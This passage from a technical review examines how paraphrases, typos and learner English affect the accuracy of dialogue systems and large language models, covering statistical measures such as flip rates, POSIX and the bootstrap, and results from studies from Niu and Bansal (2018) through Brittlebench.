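Choosing the worst type of alteration causes a similar bias. For each group of alterations, Romanou and colleagues report the drop in accuracy between the original questions and the most damaging alteration. Their word-level group contains six alterations, and each of the others contains three. If no alteration had any effect and each accuracy figure had an independent standard error of 1 point, the worst of three would average 0.85 points below the true accuracy, and the worst of six 1.27 points. Researchers can avoid this bias by identifying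 the worst alteration on half of the seeds and measuring its effect on the other half.

### Measures that use probabilities

Flip rates don't measure changes in how likely a reply is. Suppose the chatbot gives the correct reply in nine out of ten runs of the seed and six out of ten runs of the variant. The majority vote is correct both times, so no flip is counted, even though guests who use the variant are four times as likely to get a wrong reply.

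The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* captures this difference. If P and Q are the shares of each reply for the seed and the variant, and M is the average of the two,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_k P(k) log₂(P(k)/M(k)) + ½ Σ_k Q(k) log₂(Q(k)/M(k)).

The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two inputs never get the same reply. In this example it is 0.09. Chance alone usually makes it greater than 0, so Yang and colleagues checked how often chance gave an average divergence as large as the real one. They pooled ten replies to the original and ten to the altered input, split them randomly into two groups of ten, and recalculated the divergence. They repeated this for 10,000 reshuffles.

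POSIX, the prompt-sensitivity index that Chatterjee and colleagues proposed, uses the model's own probabilities. For N wordings x_1 to x_N of a question, let y_j be the reply to x_j and L_j its length in tokens (words or pieces of words). The score for the question is

ψ = (1/(N(N − 1))) Σ_i Σ_j (1/L_j) |log(P(y_j|x_i) / P(y_j|x_j))|,

and POSIX is the average of ψ over all questions. Each term measures how much the probability of a reply changes when the model receives a different wording. Suppose the reply to the seed has 10 tokens and a probability of 0.20, which falls to 0.02 given the variant. With natural logarithms, that contributes 2.30/10 = 0.23. If the reply to the variant has 5 tokens and its probability falls from 0.30 to 0.15 given the seed, that contributes 0.69/5 = 0.14. The score is the average, about 0.18.

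Chatterjee and colleagues designed POSIX to reflect how many different replies the model gives, how evenly they are spread, how much their meanings differ and how much the probability of any one reply varies. It needs no answer key, and it gives identical inputs a score of 0 even if the sampled replies differ, so random variation between runs does not inflate the score the way it inflates the flip rate.

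POSIX has two drawbacks for testing a chatbot. First, many commercial services don't provide the probabilities it needs. Second, it measures changes in wording as well as meaning, and dividing by length can hide a change in a crucial word. If the first word of a 50-token reply is "yes", and a paraphrase lowers the probability of that word from 0.9 to 0.1 but affects nothing else, the term is only 0.04. A harmless change in the likely phrasing of the whole reply could easily score higher.

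### Statistical tests

The analysis should pair each variant with its seed. In the example, accuracy fell by one point because 60 answers changed from right to wrong and 50 changed from wrong to right. If rewording had no effect on average, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 39% of the time. The fall may well be due to chance.

The standard error of the mean change is √((F − Δ²)/N), where F is the flip rate and Δ the mean change. Here it is 1.05 points, which gives a 95% interval from −3.1 to +1.1 for the mean change. Treating the seeds and variants as two unrelated sets of questions would raise the standard error to 1.8 points. Subtracting a rerun rate of 4%, also measured on 1,000 independent pairs, from the flip rate leaves 7 points, with an interval of roughly 4.7 to 9.3. There is therefore strong evidence that wording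 matters, but no good evidence that rewording lowers average accuracy.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions, from *prediction noise*, which comes from random variation in the replies. Averaging several replies to each question reduces only prediction noise. On a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired test could detect a difference between two typical models with about 50% accuracy only if it was at least 11 percentage points. A paired test could detect a difference of 8 points, and a paired test on averaged replies could detect 2 to 4.

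Averaging over runs helps less in the hotel example, because most of the flips there come from wording. Even unlimited runs of every input would reduce the standard error only from 1.05 to 0.84 points. If the tester has unused seeds, adding them is a better use of the budget because it reduces both kinds of noise. Messing found the same on a large multiple-choice test, where sending each question three times led to errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spreading the calls over more questions and wordings. The tester still needs a second run to separate the effect of wording from chance, but a third run helps less than a new seed would.

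Results for variants of the same seed are not independent, because a question that confuses the chatbot in one wording often does so in others. With k variants per seed and a correlation of ρ between their results, the variance of the average is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent variants. For 200 seeds with five variants each and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 1,000 variants give about as much information as 333 independent ones.

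The *bootstrap* handles this without any need to estimate ρ:

1. Draw 200 seeds at random from the 200, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Include all the variants and reruns of each seed drawn.
3. Calculate the flip rate, the rerun rate and the difference between them.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

Yang and colleagues preserve the pairing the same way, by using one draw of prompts for both conditions. The right unit to draw depends on the claim. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Drawing seeds is right for estimating the second, which is what a hotel normally wants to know. Romanou and colleagues drew whole benchmarks from a set of only six, so their intervals show how much the results depend on the choice of benchmark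 but do not directly measure the uncertainty from questions or runs.

Resampling seeds cannot reveal an error that all the seeds share. If one judge scores every reply, or one system prompt precedes every question, adding more questions does not change its influence. In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as questions were added, because the intervals narrowed while the shared error did not shrink. A tester who wants to draw conclusions beyond one judge and one system prompt should repeat part of the test with others. In Messing's safety test, using three judges and three wordings of their instructions instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Adding two more wordings and running everything eight times reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

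## Results on the dialogue systems of 2018

In 2018, Niu and Bansal tested three dialogue systems for over-sensitivity and over-stability. The systems are now obsolete, but the results show how easy it is to misread a drop in a score, or the lack of one.

### The Ubuntu task and its scores

Two of the systems gave technical support for Ubuntu. They learned from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, which contains about a million conversations from Ubuntu chat logs. Each system had to write the next message in a conversation.

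The first system, VHRED, has an encoder and a decoder, like the pointer-generator network that produced the paraphrases. A third network between them summarizes the conversation so far. VHRED also has a random component, and Niu and Bansal added an attention mechanism.

The second system, Reranking-RL, used reinforcement learning to avoid dull replies. For each reply G it generated during training, the reward was −log P(G|S_R), where P(G|S_R) is the calculated probability of G following a randomly chosen message S_R from another conversation. This reward is low for a reply such as "ok" that could follow almost anything.

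The scores come from Serban, Klinger and colleagues (2016), in *Multiresolution Recurrent Neural Networks*. A program searches each reply for technical verbs from a list of 192, such as "install", and for technical nouns from a list of 3,115. It compares them with those in the message that a person actually wrote at that point. If P is the share of the system's terms that the person also used, and R the share of the person's terms that the system used, the score is

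F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the system mentions "install" and "download" where the person mentioned only "install", P is 1/2, R is 1 and F1 is 67%.

The table gives both scores as percentages, with the relative change from the unaltered messages in brackets. A dagger marks a statistically significant change (p < 0.05).

| Messages | VHRED, verbs | VHRED, nouns | Reranking-RL, verbs | Reranking-RL, nouns |
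|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.94 | 3.52 | 5.67 | 3.73 |
| *Meant to keep the meaning* | | | | |
| Neighbouring words swapped | 6.10† (+3%) | 3.42 (−3%) | 5.49† (−3%) | 3.56† (−5%) |
| Common words removed | 5.49† (−8%) | 3.44 (−2%) | 5.51† (−3%) | 4.09† (+10%) |
| PPDB paraphrases | 5.38† (−9%) | 3.18† (−10%) | 5.28† (−7%) | 3.07† (−18%) |
| Generated paraphrases | 4.25† (−28%) | 2.48† (−30%) | 4.47† (−21%) | 2.63† (−29%) |
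| Grammar errors | 5.60† (−6%) | 3.09† (−12%) | 5.33† (−6%) | 3.25† (−13%) |
| *Meant to change the meaning* | | | | |
| Negation added | 6.06 (+2%) | 3.42 (−3%) | 5.61 (−1%) | 3.79 (+2%) |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 5.85 (−2%) | 3.56 (+1%) | 5.68 (0%) | 3.70 (−1%) |

PPDB paraphrases, generated paraphrases and grammar errors significantly lowered both scores of both systems. But two other significant changes were improvements. VHRED scored slightly better on verbs when neighbouring words were swapped, and Reranking-RL scored 10% better on nouns when common words were missing. Neither system plausibly understood the damaged messages better, so the scores evidently also depend on things other than understanding.

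### What the drops mean

The generated paraphrases reduced performance by far the most, but only three of the ten published examples clearly called for the same reply as the original. If three in ten paraphrases lost the term the reply depended on, that alone could explain VHRED's drop.

The drop depends on whether the missing words carried information, not on the size of the alteration. Removing common words changed the average embedding of VHRED's input even more than paraphrasing did, but lowered its scores by only 8% on verbs and 2% on nouns.

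The low starting scores are a bigger problem. A reply that shares no technical terms with the person's message scores zero, so rewording the message cannot lower its score. The test therefore measures the effect of wording only on the minority of replies that shared a term with the original message. Serban and colleagues had people rate replies from an earlier relative of VHRED that lacked the random component and scored 4.34 on verbs and 2.22 on nouns. The replies were mostly readable but off topic, averaging 2.98 for fluency and 1.01 for relevance on a scale from 0 to 4.

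*Generative Deep Neural Networks for Dialogue* (2016) had already reported higher scores than Niu and Bansal's best, 6.74 on verbs and 3.97 on nouns, which they describe as the state of the art. One version of a system called MrRNN scored 11.43 on verbs, and another scored 6.31 on nouns. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the version with the high verb score first plans which technical terms to use and then writes a sentence around them, which suits this way of scoring.

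A good reply can also score zero if it shares no technical terms with the reply in the log. For example, when a user's screen stays black, the system may correctly recommend a driver, while the person in the log asked which graphics card it was. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) found that scores based on a single reference reply did not correlate at all with human judgement on Ubuntu conversations. Those scores were borrowed from machine translation, so this is only indirect evidence against counting technical terms, but counting terms also relies on a single reference.

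### Training on altered messages

Niu and Bansal then continued training the systems on altered messages, each paired with the original reply. They tested the retrained systems on conversations outside the training data. In a separate comparison for each retrained VHRED, people read 100 pairs of replies, one from the retrained system and one from the original, and chose the better reply in each pair. The table gives the scores for verbs and nouns, followed by the human choices.

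| VHRED retrained on | Altered messages | Unaltered messages | Retrained better | Tie | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring words swapped | 6.47, 3.64 | 6.42, 3.74 | 49% | 19% | 32% |
| Common words removed | 6.23, 3.82 | 6.29, 3.71 | 45% | 19% | 36% |
| PPDB paraphrases | 6.39, 3.83 | 6.32, 3.87 | 37% | 22% | 41% |
| Generated paraphrases | 5.89, 3.60 | 6.11, 3.66 | 41% | 26% | 33% |
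| Grammar errors | 5.93, 3.67 | 6.05, 3.69 | 41% | 29% | 30% |
| All five kinds | not reported | 6.74, 3.97 | 49% | 22% | 28% |

Retraining recovered nearly all of the lost performance. It also significantly raised the scores on unaltered messages, except for the verb score after training on grammar errors. Reranking-RL improved in the same way, though Niu and Bansal did not retrain it on messages with common words removed.

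These figures give a second way to judge how much content the generated paraphrases had lost, because training cannot restore information missing from a message. After retraining, VHRED scored 4% lower on paraphrased messages than on unaltered ones for verbs and 2% lower for nouns. For Reranking-RL, the gaps were 10% and 14%. This suggests that lost content caused a small part of VHRED's original drop and perhaps half of Reranking-RL's. This estimate is rough because a retrained system may also have learned to guess what the paraphraser tends to leave out.

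The gains on unaltered messages probably have little to do with paraphrasing itself. Swapping neighbouring words had hardly hurt VHRED, yet training on swapped words helped about as much as training on PPDB paraphrases. Any variation in the training messages may make it harder for a system to memorize them. Longer training might also explain some of the gain. Niu and Bansal checked for a similar effect when they trained on messages with a changed meaning, but they describe no such check for these gains.

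The human comparison supports the retraining only weakly. The system trained on all five kinds of alteration won 49 comparisons and lost 28, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time if the two systems were equally good. None of the other results is significant at the 5% level. The system trained on PPDB paraphrases had the highest noun score of the systems trained on a single kind of alteration, but it won 37 comparisons and lost 41. That difference is well within chance, but it gives no reason to think that the higher score meant better replies. Judges who didn't know Ubuntu may have missed technical improvements.

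### Why subword units helped with grammar errors

VHRED originally had a separate vocabulary entry for every word, so it had to learn from examples that "install" and "installs" are related. Niu and Bansal replaced the words with *subword units* using byte pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit. After 5,000 such steps, common words are single units and rarer ones are split, for example "cakes" into "cake" and "s". An error in the ending then leaves the rest of the word recognizable.

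| VHRED with | Unaltered | Grammar errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 5.94, 3.52 | 5.60, 3.09 | 0.34, 0.43 |
| Subword units | 5.99, 3.66 | 5.86, 3.54 | 0.13, 0.12 |

Subword units removed 62% of the loss on verbs and 72% of the loss on nouns, without any training on errors. The remaining loss was no longer significant. Subword units also cut the vocabulary by about three quarters, to 5,121 units. They suited this test well because many of the inserted errors were wrong endings. They would help less with a missing word or a wrong preposition. Niu and Bansal recommend them only against grammar errors.

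### Messages with a changed meaning

Adding "not" to the first verb of each message, or replacing a word with its opposite, barely changed any of the scores. A system that understood the new message should have matched the old reply less often. Niu and Bansal conclude that both systems failed to account for the change.

They also compared the replies to altered and unaltered messages, using the cosine similarity of the replies' average embeddings. For VHRED this was 0.69 when a negation was added, 0.66 when a word was replaced with its antonym, and 0.71 when neighbouring words were swapped. Many replies must therefore have changed, even though the average score did not. The systems reacted to a negation, but only about as much as to a harmless word swap. PPDB paraphrases changed VHRED's replies more than any of these (0.58).

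The score would also miss a correct switch from "You should install it" to "You shouldn't install it", because both contain the same technical verb.

To make the systems more sensitive, Niu and Bansal added a penalty during training. With s for the original message, a for the altered one and t for the reply, it was

max(0, 0.1 + log P(t|a) − log P(t|s)).

The penalty disappears once the reply is at least 1.11 times as probable after the original message as after the altered one. This first version did not work on systems that were already trained, because they already nearly always assigned the person's real reply a higher probability after the original message, which is further evidence that the change affected them. Niu and Bansal avoided this problem by using the system's own reply as t.

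After retraining, VHRED's scores on negated messages fell to 5.01 and 3.12, as intended, while its scores on unaltered messages stayed about the same. But a lower score means only that the replies differed more from the old ones. In the published example, the system answered a negated message by writing twice that it didn't know how to do that.

### A system that hardly needed the words

The third system, DynoNet, had a different task, called CoCoA or MutualFriends. *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (He, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2017) describes the task. Two players each had a list of 5 to 12 friends, with details such as school and employer. Exactly one friend was on both lists, and the players had to find out who it was by chatting. At any point a player could guess by selecting a friend, and the other player could see the guess.

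Niu and Bansal let two copies of DynoNet play each other. The alterations that had worked on the Ubuntu systems had no effect, so they tried much more drastic ones.

| Messages | Games completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94% | 16.06 |
| All words random except names and other entities | 95% | 17.19 |
| All words random | 82% | 22.87 |
| Entities replaced by misleading ones | 77% | 24.11 |

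The design of DynoNet explains the second row. DynoNet stores the friends and their details as a network of linked points. When a message mentions Google, a program finds the word and updates the point for Google, and the update spreads to the friends who work there. In this game, a player who mentions Google usually has friends there, so the name alone conveys most of the message. The third row shows how well a player can do by guessing, given a short list and several attempts.

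Niu and Bansal write that the two copies paid "zero attention" to anything but the entities. The completion rates support this, but the games took 7% more turns when the other words were scrambled, so those words may have helped a little.

DynoNet would have appeared perfectly robust if tested only with paraphrases and grammar errors, but it would presumably respond to "none of my friends work at Google" much as it would to "all my friends work at Google".

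Other systems of the time had the same weakness. Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step. On everyday conversations, a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) had a perplexity of 28.73. Shuffling the words within every earlier message raised it by only 0.15. The same change raised the perplexity of an older type of network by 3.37, from 32.90. On the mutual-friends task, shuffling the words raised the transformer's perplexity by 0.07, while removing all nouns raised it by 1.50.

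### Later tests with a better answer key

The next tests mostly examined the part of a dialogue system that works out what the user wants, which for a hotel request might be the area, price range and number of nights. These details have a right answer, so the tests avoid the problem of judging replies against a single reference. Many of the tests used MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations on topics such as hotels, restaurants and trains.

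The effect of paraphrasing depended heavily on how much the wording changed. In *CoCo*, Li, Yavuz and colleagues (2020) translated users' messages into German and back, which lowered accuracy by at most 2%. When they changed what the user was asking for, one system's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 18.6%. Those requests combined details in ways that were rare in the training data, so the fall was due to unfamiliar requests as well as over-stability.

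In *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020) tested a system based on the language model BERT. Paraphrases that replaced 74% of the words lowered its F1 score from 93.40 to 88.51, while milder changes to single words lowered it only to 90.96. Human checkers found that the expected answer was wrong for about 2% of the paraphrases and 3% of the word-level variants, so invalid inputs could account for up to half of the first drop and all of the second.

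Liu and colleagues also asked people to speak requests in their own words and transcribed them with software. BERT scored only 65.22 on these transcripts. They contained recognition errors, but the researchers judged that varied wording contributed to 44% of BERT's mistakes. Training on artificially altered messages raised the score to 69.12, so the alterations captured some, but far from all, of the variation in real speech.

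Performance dropped more in systems with little training data. In *RADDLE*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) allowed only 50 training examples per subject and paid people to rewrite users' messages. The table shows how often each system got every detail of the request right.

| System | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Lengthened | With typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLOIST | 53.17% | 40.27% | 37.18% | 38.21% | 22.73% |
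| GPT-2 | 40.52% | 31.36% | 28.82% | 30.40% | 22.31% |
| DAMD | 14.18% | 6.75% | 5.78% | 7.08% | 5.33% |

Variety in the training data mattered as well as quantity. In *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling in Goal-oriented Dialog*, Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021) tested BERT on two sets of requests that trained staff had paraphrased. Its accuracy at recognizing the type of request fell by 18.6% on ATIS, a set of questions about air travel, but by only 0.2% on SNIPS, a set of commands for a voice assistant. Apart from names and other details, ATIS contains about half as many different words as SNIPS. Its labels also associate "flight" and "plane" with different types of request, even where the words are interchangeable, so BERT's errors came partly from a quirk in its training data. Adding automatically generated paraphrases to that data raised accuracy on the ATIS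 paraphrases from 77.8% to 91.4%.

Sengupta and colleagues also found that changed word forms lowered BERT's score by at most 1.1 points. This fits the result from 2018, since BERT uses subword units. But the same units made it handle text in capital letters poorly. It split "WOULD" into "W", "O", "U" and "LD", and its accuracy on SNIPS dropped from about 98% to 23% when users' messages were all in capitals.

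Most of these studies compared average scores. In *Know Thy Strengths*, Cho, Sankar and colleagues (2021) instead counted how often a system was right on both the original message and its paraphrase, which changed the ranking. TripPy, which copies details from the conversation, was right on 62.3% of the originals but only 36.2% of the pairs. SOLOIST, which writes the details out word by word, was right on 54.8% of the originals and 44.5% of the pairs. TripPy therefore kept about 58% of its correct answers when the wording changed, and SOLOIST kept 81%. When Cho and colleagues replaced names with scrambled ones that were not in either system's training data, TripPy got more pairs right than SOLOIST, 16.5% against 10.7%.

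## Results on large language models

Large language models keep more of their correct answers when inputs are reworded than the dialogue systems of 2021 did. The better of those systems kept 81%, while GPT-4.1 kept between 89% and 98% in tests by Faghih and colleagues, depending on the kind of question. The comparison is somewhat biased in GPT-4.1's favor, because they used its most common result across several wordings, so a single bad reply could not make it fail a question. Misspellings and learners' English seem to do more damage than paraphrases. The most alarming figures come from alterations that few users would produce or that changed the question's meaning.

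### Stable averages, changing answers

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, four from OpenAI and nine open-weight ones with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote free-form answers to 1,129 short factual questions from SimpleQA, 511 questions from TruthfulQA, 989 school maths problems from GSM8K and 152 harder ones from MATH-500. Average accuracy across the paraphrases was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording, and never more than 7.3 points away.

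The mismatch rate, which is how often the result on the original wording differed from the most common result, was often much larger than the change in accuracy.

| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9% | 9.1% | 3.1% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 16.4% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 15.0% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6% | 19.0% | 10.6% | 22.0% |
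| Qwen3 0.6B | 9.1% | 21.9% | 17.7% | 23.3% |

The paper highlights rates above 23%, which come from its two smallest models. A low rate isn't always a good sign. Llama 3.1 8B looks very consistent on SimpleQA because it declined to answer 96% of the questions.

Many of the changes on SimpleQA were between a wrong answer and no answer. GPT-4o declined 56% of the questions in their original wording, and 66% when each question was scored by the model's most common result across the paraphrases. It also lost 32% of its correct answers on SimpleQA, compared with 2% on GSM8K. Facts that a model has learned only weakly are probably the easiest to lose when the wording changes.

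The six Qwen3 models were also tested with written reasoning switched on, though on somewhat fewer questions. With reasoning, the 32B model answered 70% of TruthfulQA questions correctly in every wording, up from 44%, and its mismatch rate fell from 13.7% to 9.5%. On SimpleQA, however, its mismatch rate rose from 15.0% to 20.5%. Reasoning may help a model recognize that a question is misleading, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

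The study measured no rerun rate, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

### How much invalid paraphrases could explain

On GSM8K, all 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points of average accuracy on the paraphrases, whether they started at 63% or 95%. If wording were the problem, the strongest models should have lost much less than the weakest.

Invalid paraphrases would produce this pattern, because they lower every model's score by about the same amount. People disagreed with the validity filter on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs they checked. If 7.6% of the paraphrases had a different correct answer, a model that solved 94% of the problems could lose up to 7 points without making any new mistakes. GPT-4.1 lost 4.3 points. Its score fell by only 0.4 points when each problem was scored by the most common result, which one or two invalid paraphrases can't change.

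Invalid paraphrases also affect the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording. On GSM8K, this share was 70% for GPT-4.1, compared with 94% for the original wording alone. The questions had 8.4 paraphrases on average, so if the invalid ones were spread evenly, about half of the questions would have at least one. The 24-point gap is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4.1 is unreliable at school maths.

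On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 answered 76% of questions correctly in the original wording, but only 59% correctly in every wording. People agreed with the filter on 98% of the TruthfulQA pairs, so with a similar number of paraphrases per question, invalid paraphrases could explain only part of this gap.

### Letting a model paraphrase its own question

A model that can answer one wording of a question but not another might do better by considering several wordings. Faghih and colleagues told seven models to write a few paraphrases of each SimpleQA question and then answer with the paraphrases in view. Six of the seven gave more correct answers. The last column shows the share of attempted answers that were correct, calculated from their figures.

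| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 45% → 49% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 19% → 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 9% → 10% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 5% → 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 21% → 16% |
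| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 17% → 5% |

Most of the gain came from attempting more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose by 3 points and its wrong answers by 29. Only GPT-4.1 gave more correct answers with almost no increase in wrong ones. GPT-4o, the only model that gave fewer correct answers, attempted fewer questions but got a larger share of them right.

### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues tested more kinds of alteration. The October 2026 version of Brittlebench evaluates Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight Llama and Qwen models on six multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA. The table shows how many points of accuracy the models lost, averaged over the six tests. A negative number is a gain.

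| Alteration | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4.28 | 9.32 | 7.08 to 9.32 |
| Common words deleted | 4.56 | 8.34 | 5.05 to 6.99 |
| Runs of spaces inserted | 6.49 | 4.50 | 1.23 to 9.42 |
| Words split | 1.90 | 3.55 | 0.46 to 6.28 |
| Words merged | 1.92 | 3.78 | −0.02 to 2.45 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.19 | 3.68 | −0.05 to 1.10 |
| Paraphrase, new words | 0.08 | 4.83 | −2.73 to 0.83 |
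| Paraphrase, new structure | 0.38 | 5.66 | −2.37 to 1.18 |
| Paraphrase, no rules | −0.07 | 4.55 | −3.23 to 0.58 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 1.87 | 0.77 | 4.64 to 21.61 |

The paper's headline figures use the worst alteration in each group. For word-level changes, they are 6.49 points for Claude, from inserted spaces, and 9.32 points for GPT-5, from typing errors. For paraphrases, they are 0.38 points for Claude and 5.66 points for GPT-5.

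The word-level alterations were drastic. The typing-error program had a 50% chance of altering each word and was also set to 50% for each character. The space program had a 10% chance of adding up to ten spaces after any character, which would break up about one in three five-letter words. By comparison, editors make about 10 corrections per 100 words in learners' writing. When Romanou and colleagues varied the number of typing errors for two of the open-weight models, accuracy fell more or less steadily as errors increased, so a guest's one or two slips should reduce accuracy much less than the alterations in the table did.

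Claude's results also show roughly how noisy the measurements are. Adding five spaces to each end of the question raised its accuracy by 1.46 points, and adding five line breaks raised it by 1.00. Its losses on paraphrases were smaller than either gain, so they are not evidence that paraphrasing affected its accuracy.

GPT-5's results are harder to interpret. Running with minimal reasoning, it got only 74.0% of the original questions right, compared with 81.5% for the open-weight Qwen3 32B. It lost at least 3.5 points on every alteration except the characters added at the ends. It lost 3.68 points even when spaces were added around punctuation, while no other model lost more than 1.10. Such similar losses from such different changes may share a cause other than wording, such as a lucky run on the original questions or a difference in how the runs were set up. Rerunning the original questions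 would help settle this, but each input ran only once. The 95% interval for GPT-5's worst loss on paraphrases, which reflects the choice of tests, is also wide, from 0.69 to 12.35 points.

Newer models have replaced both of these. The ProtectionBench check, which included newer models such as Kimi K3, found no reliable shift in average choices after paraphrasing, but it measured preferences in dilemmas rather than whether answers were correct.

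### Rankings, variance and written reasoning

A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though a ranking counts as changed even if only two neighbours swap places. One such swap gives a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original order, two separate swaps give 0.89 and three give 0.83. The average correlations for Romanou and colleagues' paraphrases were between 0.84 and 0.89, equivalent to two or three swaps. Quotation marks and line breaks disturbed the order more, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63. Some of the models had very similar scores, so rerunning the test without any alteration might also have swapped a few of them.

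The alterations accounted for about half the variance in correct answers for most of the open-weight models, and more than a quarter for Claude and GPT-5. These shares are upper bounds and cover all the alterations together, including the misspellings and stray quotation marks. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that a harsher set of alterations would automatically raise them. The figures therefore don't measure how much of a chatbot's performance depends on ordinary rewording.

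In a separate analysis of Claude, written reasoning only slightly reduced the accuracy lost on altered questions. Typing errors, deleted words and inserted spaces lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without reasoning (from 92.0% to 89.2%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.0% to 90.6%). The number of wrong answers rose by about a third in both cases, so reasoning made Claude more accurate but not proportionally more robust. A judge model also rated the reasoning as slightly worse on altered questions.

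Those losses are well below the 4 to 6 points in the table for the same three alterations. The table gives each of the six tests equal weight, while the reasoning analysis pools all the questions, so large tests count for more. The reasoning analysis also leaves out replies from which the program could not extract an answer, so some of the loss in the table may come from replies the program could not read rather than wrong answers. Such replies would matter less in a chat, where a person reads them.

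Multiple-choice tests can also miss problems that appear when a model has to write something. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level alterations cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model had often copied the broken words into its code, writing "numbe r" instead of "number". On GSM8K, the same kind of alteration lowered Qwen3 32B's score by 15 points but Llama 3.3 70B's by only 3.

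### Spelling mistakes and grammar mistakes

Brittlebench does not test ordinary grammar mistakes. Its closest test deletes common words, which resembles the English of a learner who leaves out articles and prepositions, but it can remove far more of them than a learner would.

*How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* separates the effects of spelling and phrasing more clearly. The researchers altered the instruction in four translation prompts, but not the text to be translated, and tested six models on 500 passages for each of three language pairs. Misspellings did more harm than any other realistic kind of error. A learner's simplified phrasing, such as "You translate this text to", caused no significant loss, and one prompt seemed to work better with it.

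The choice of prompt mattered more than most of the errors, so a badly chosen prompt in perfect English could do worse than a good one with a few mistakes. The errors mainly made the models worse at following instructions. For example, the models added comments around the translation or wrote in the wrong language. The translations themselves stayed good. Automatic scores penalize added comments, even though a reader might not mind them.

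A much larger experiment seems to contradict this. In *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) rewrote six question sets in 18 English dialects and 20 kinds of learner English (ten first languages, each at two levels of English ability). They took the dialect features from a linguists' atlas. For the learner versions, they used a catalogue of the grammar that people master at each level, and ran a grammar checker on learners' essays to find typical mistakes. A language model applied the features one at a time, after first replacing difficult words in the learner versions. A second model checked the meaning after each step.

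Seven models scored on average 1.3 points lower on knowledge questions and 4.7 points lower on reasoning questions when the questions were written in dialect. In learner English, the average drops were 10.9 points on knowledge questions and 22.6 on reasoning questions. The drops were largest for imitations of Arabic and Turkish speakers and smallest for imitations of French and Italian speakers. Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to how much text in each language was in the models' training data, but the same pattern would appear if the errors imitated for some languages removed more information from the questions.

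There are strong signs that many of the learner versions were invalid. In WinoGrande, a model chooses which of two people or things fits a gap in a sentence, so guessing gives 50%. In basic-level learner English, all seven models scored between 38% and 47%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 91.1% to 44.6%. Because these scores are below chance, many of the sentences must have pointed to the wrong answer, unless the models often gave no usable answer.

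On GSM8K, six of the seven models scored between 74.9% and 76.7% at the basic level, down from between 91.1% and 96.4% on the original problems. The simplest explanation is that around a fifth of the problems no longer had the original answer. This fits Lee and colleagues' own check, in which people found that 16% of the alterations accepted by the second model had changed the meaning. Each question went through about two alterations. In one published example, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" became "Joe has twice many car Robert", which doesn't make clear who has more cars.

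The dialect results for GSM8K are more believable, with average losses of 1.4 to 2.5 points. But neither the dialect versions nor the learner versions isolate the effect of a grammar mistake, because dialect is not a mistake and the learner versions mix grammar errors with simpler vocabulary.

There is therefore little evidence on the effect of grammar mistakes alone. None of these experiments adds one common mistake to an otherwise correct message, confirms that the correct reply is unchanged, and compares the result with a rerun.

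### Requests without a single right answer

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) started from real requests for help with writing, such as drafting a message, editing a text or making up a story. They had a language model translate Chinese users' requests into English at set levels from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent) on five scales, which covered grammar, spelling and punctuation, vocabulary, organization, and content. The full set has 190,911 versions, and 34 open-weight models replied to the same 5,000 of them.

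The models rarely copied misspellings or grammar mistakes into their replies, but poor vocabulary or organization in the request tended to reappear. Each extra level on a scale rating the writing in the request raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5. Moving from the lowest level to the highest on one scale would therefore raise it by at most about 0.4 points. This effect is modest, but someone with weak English is likely to score low on several scales at once.

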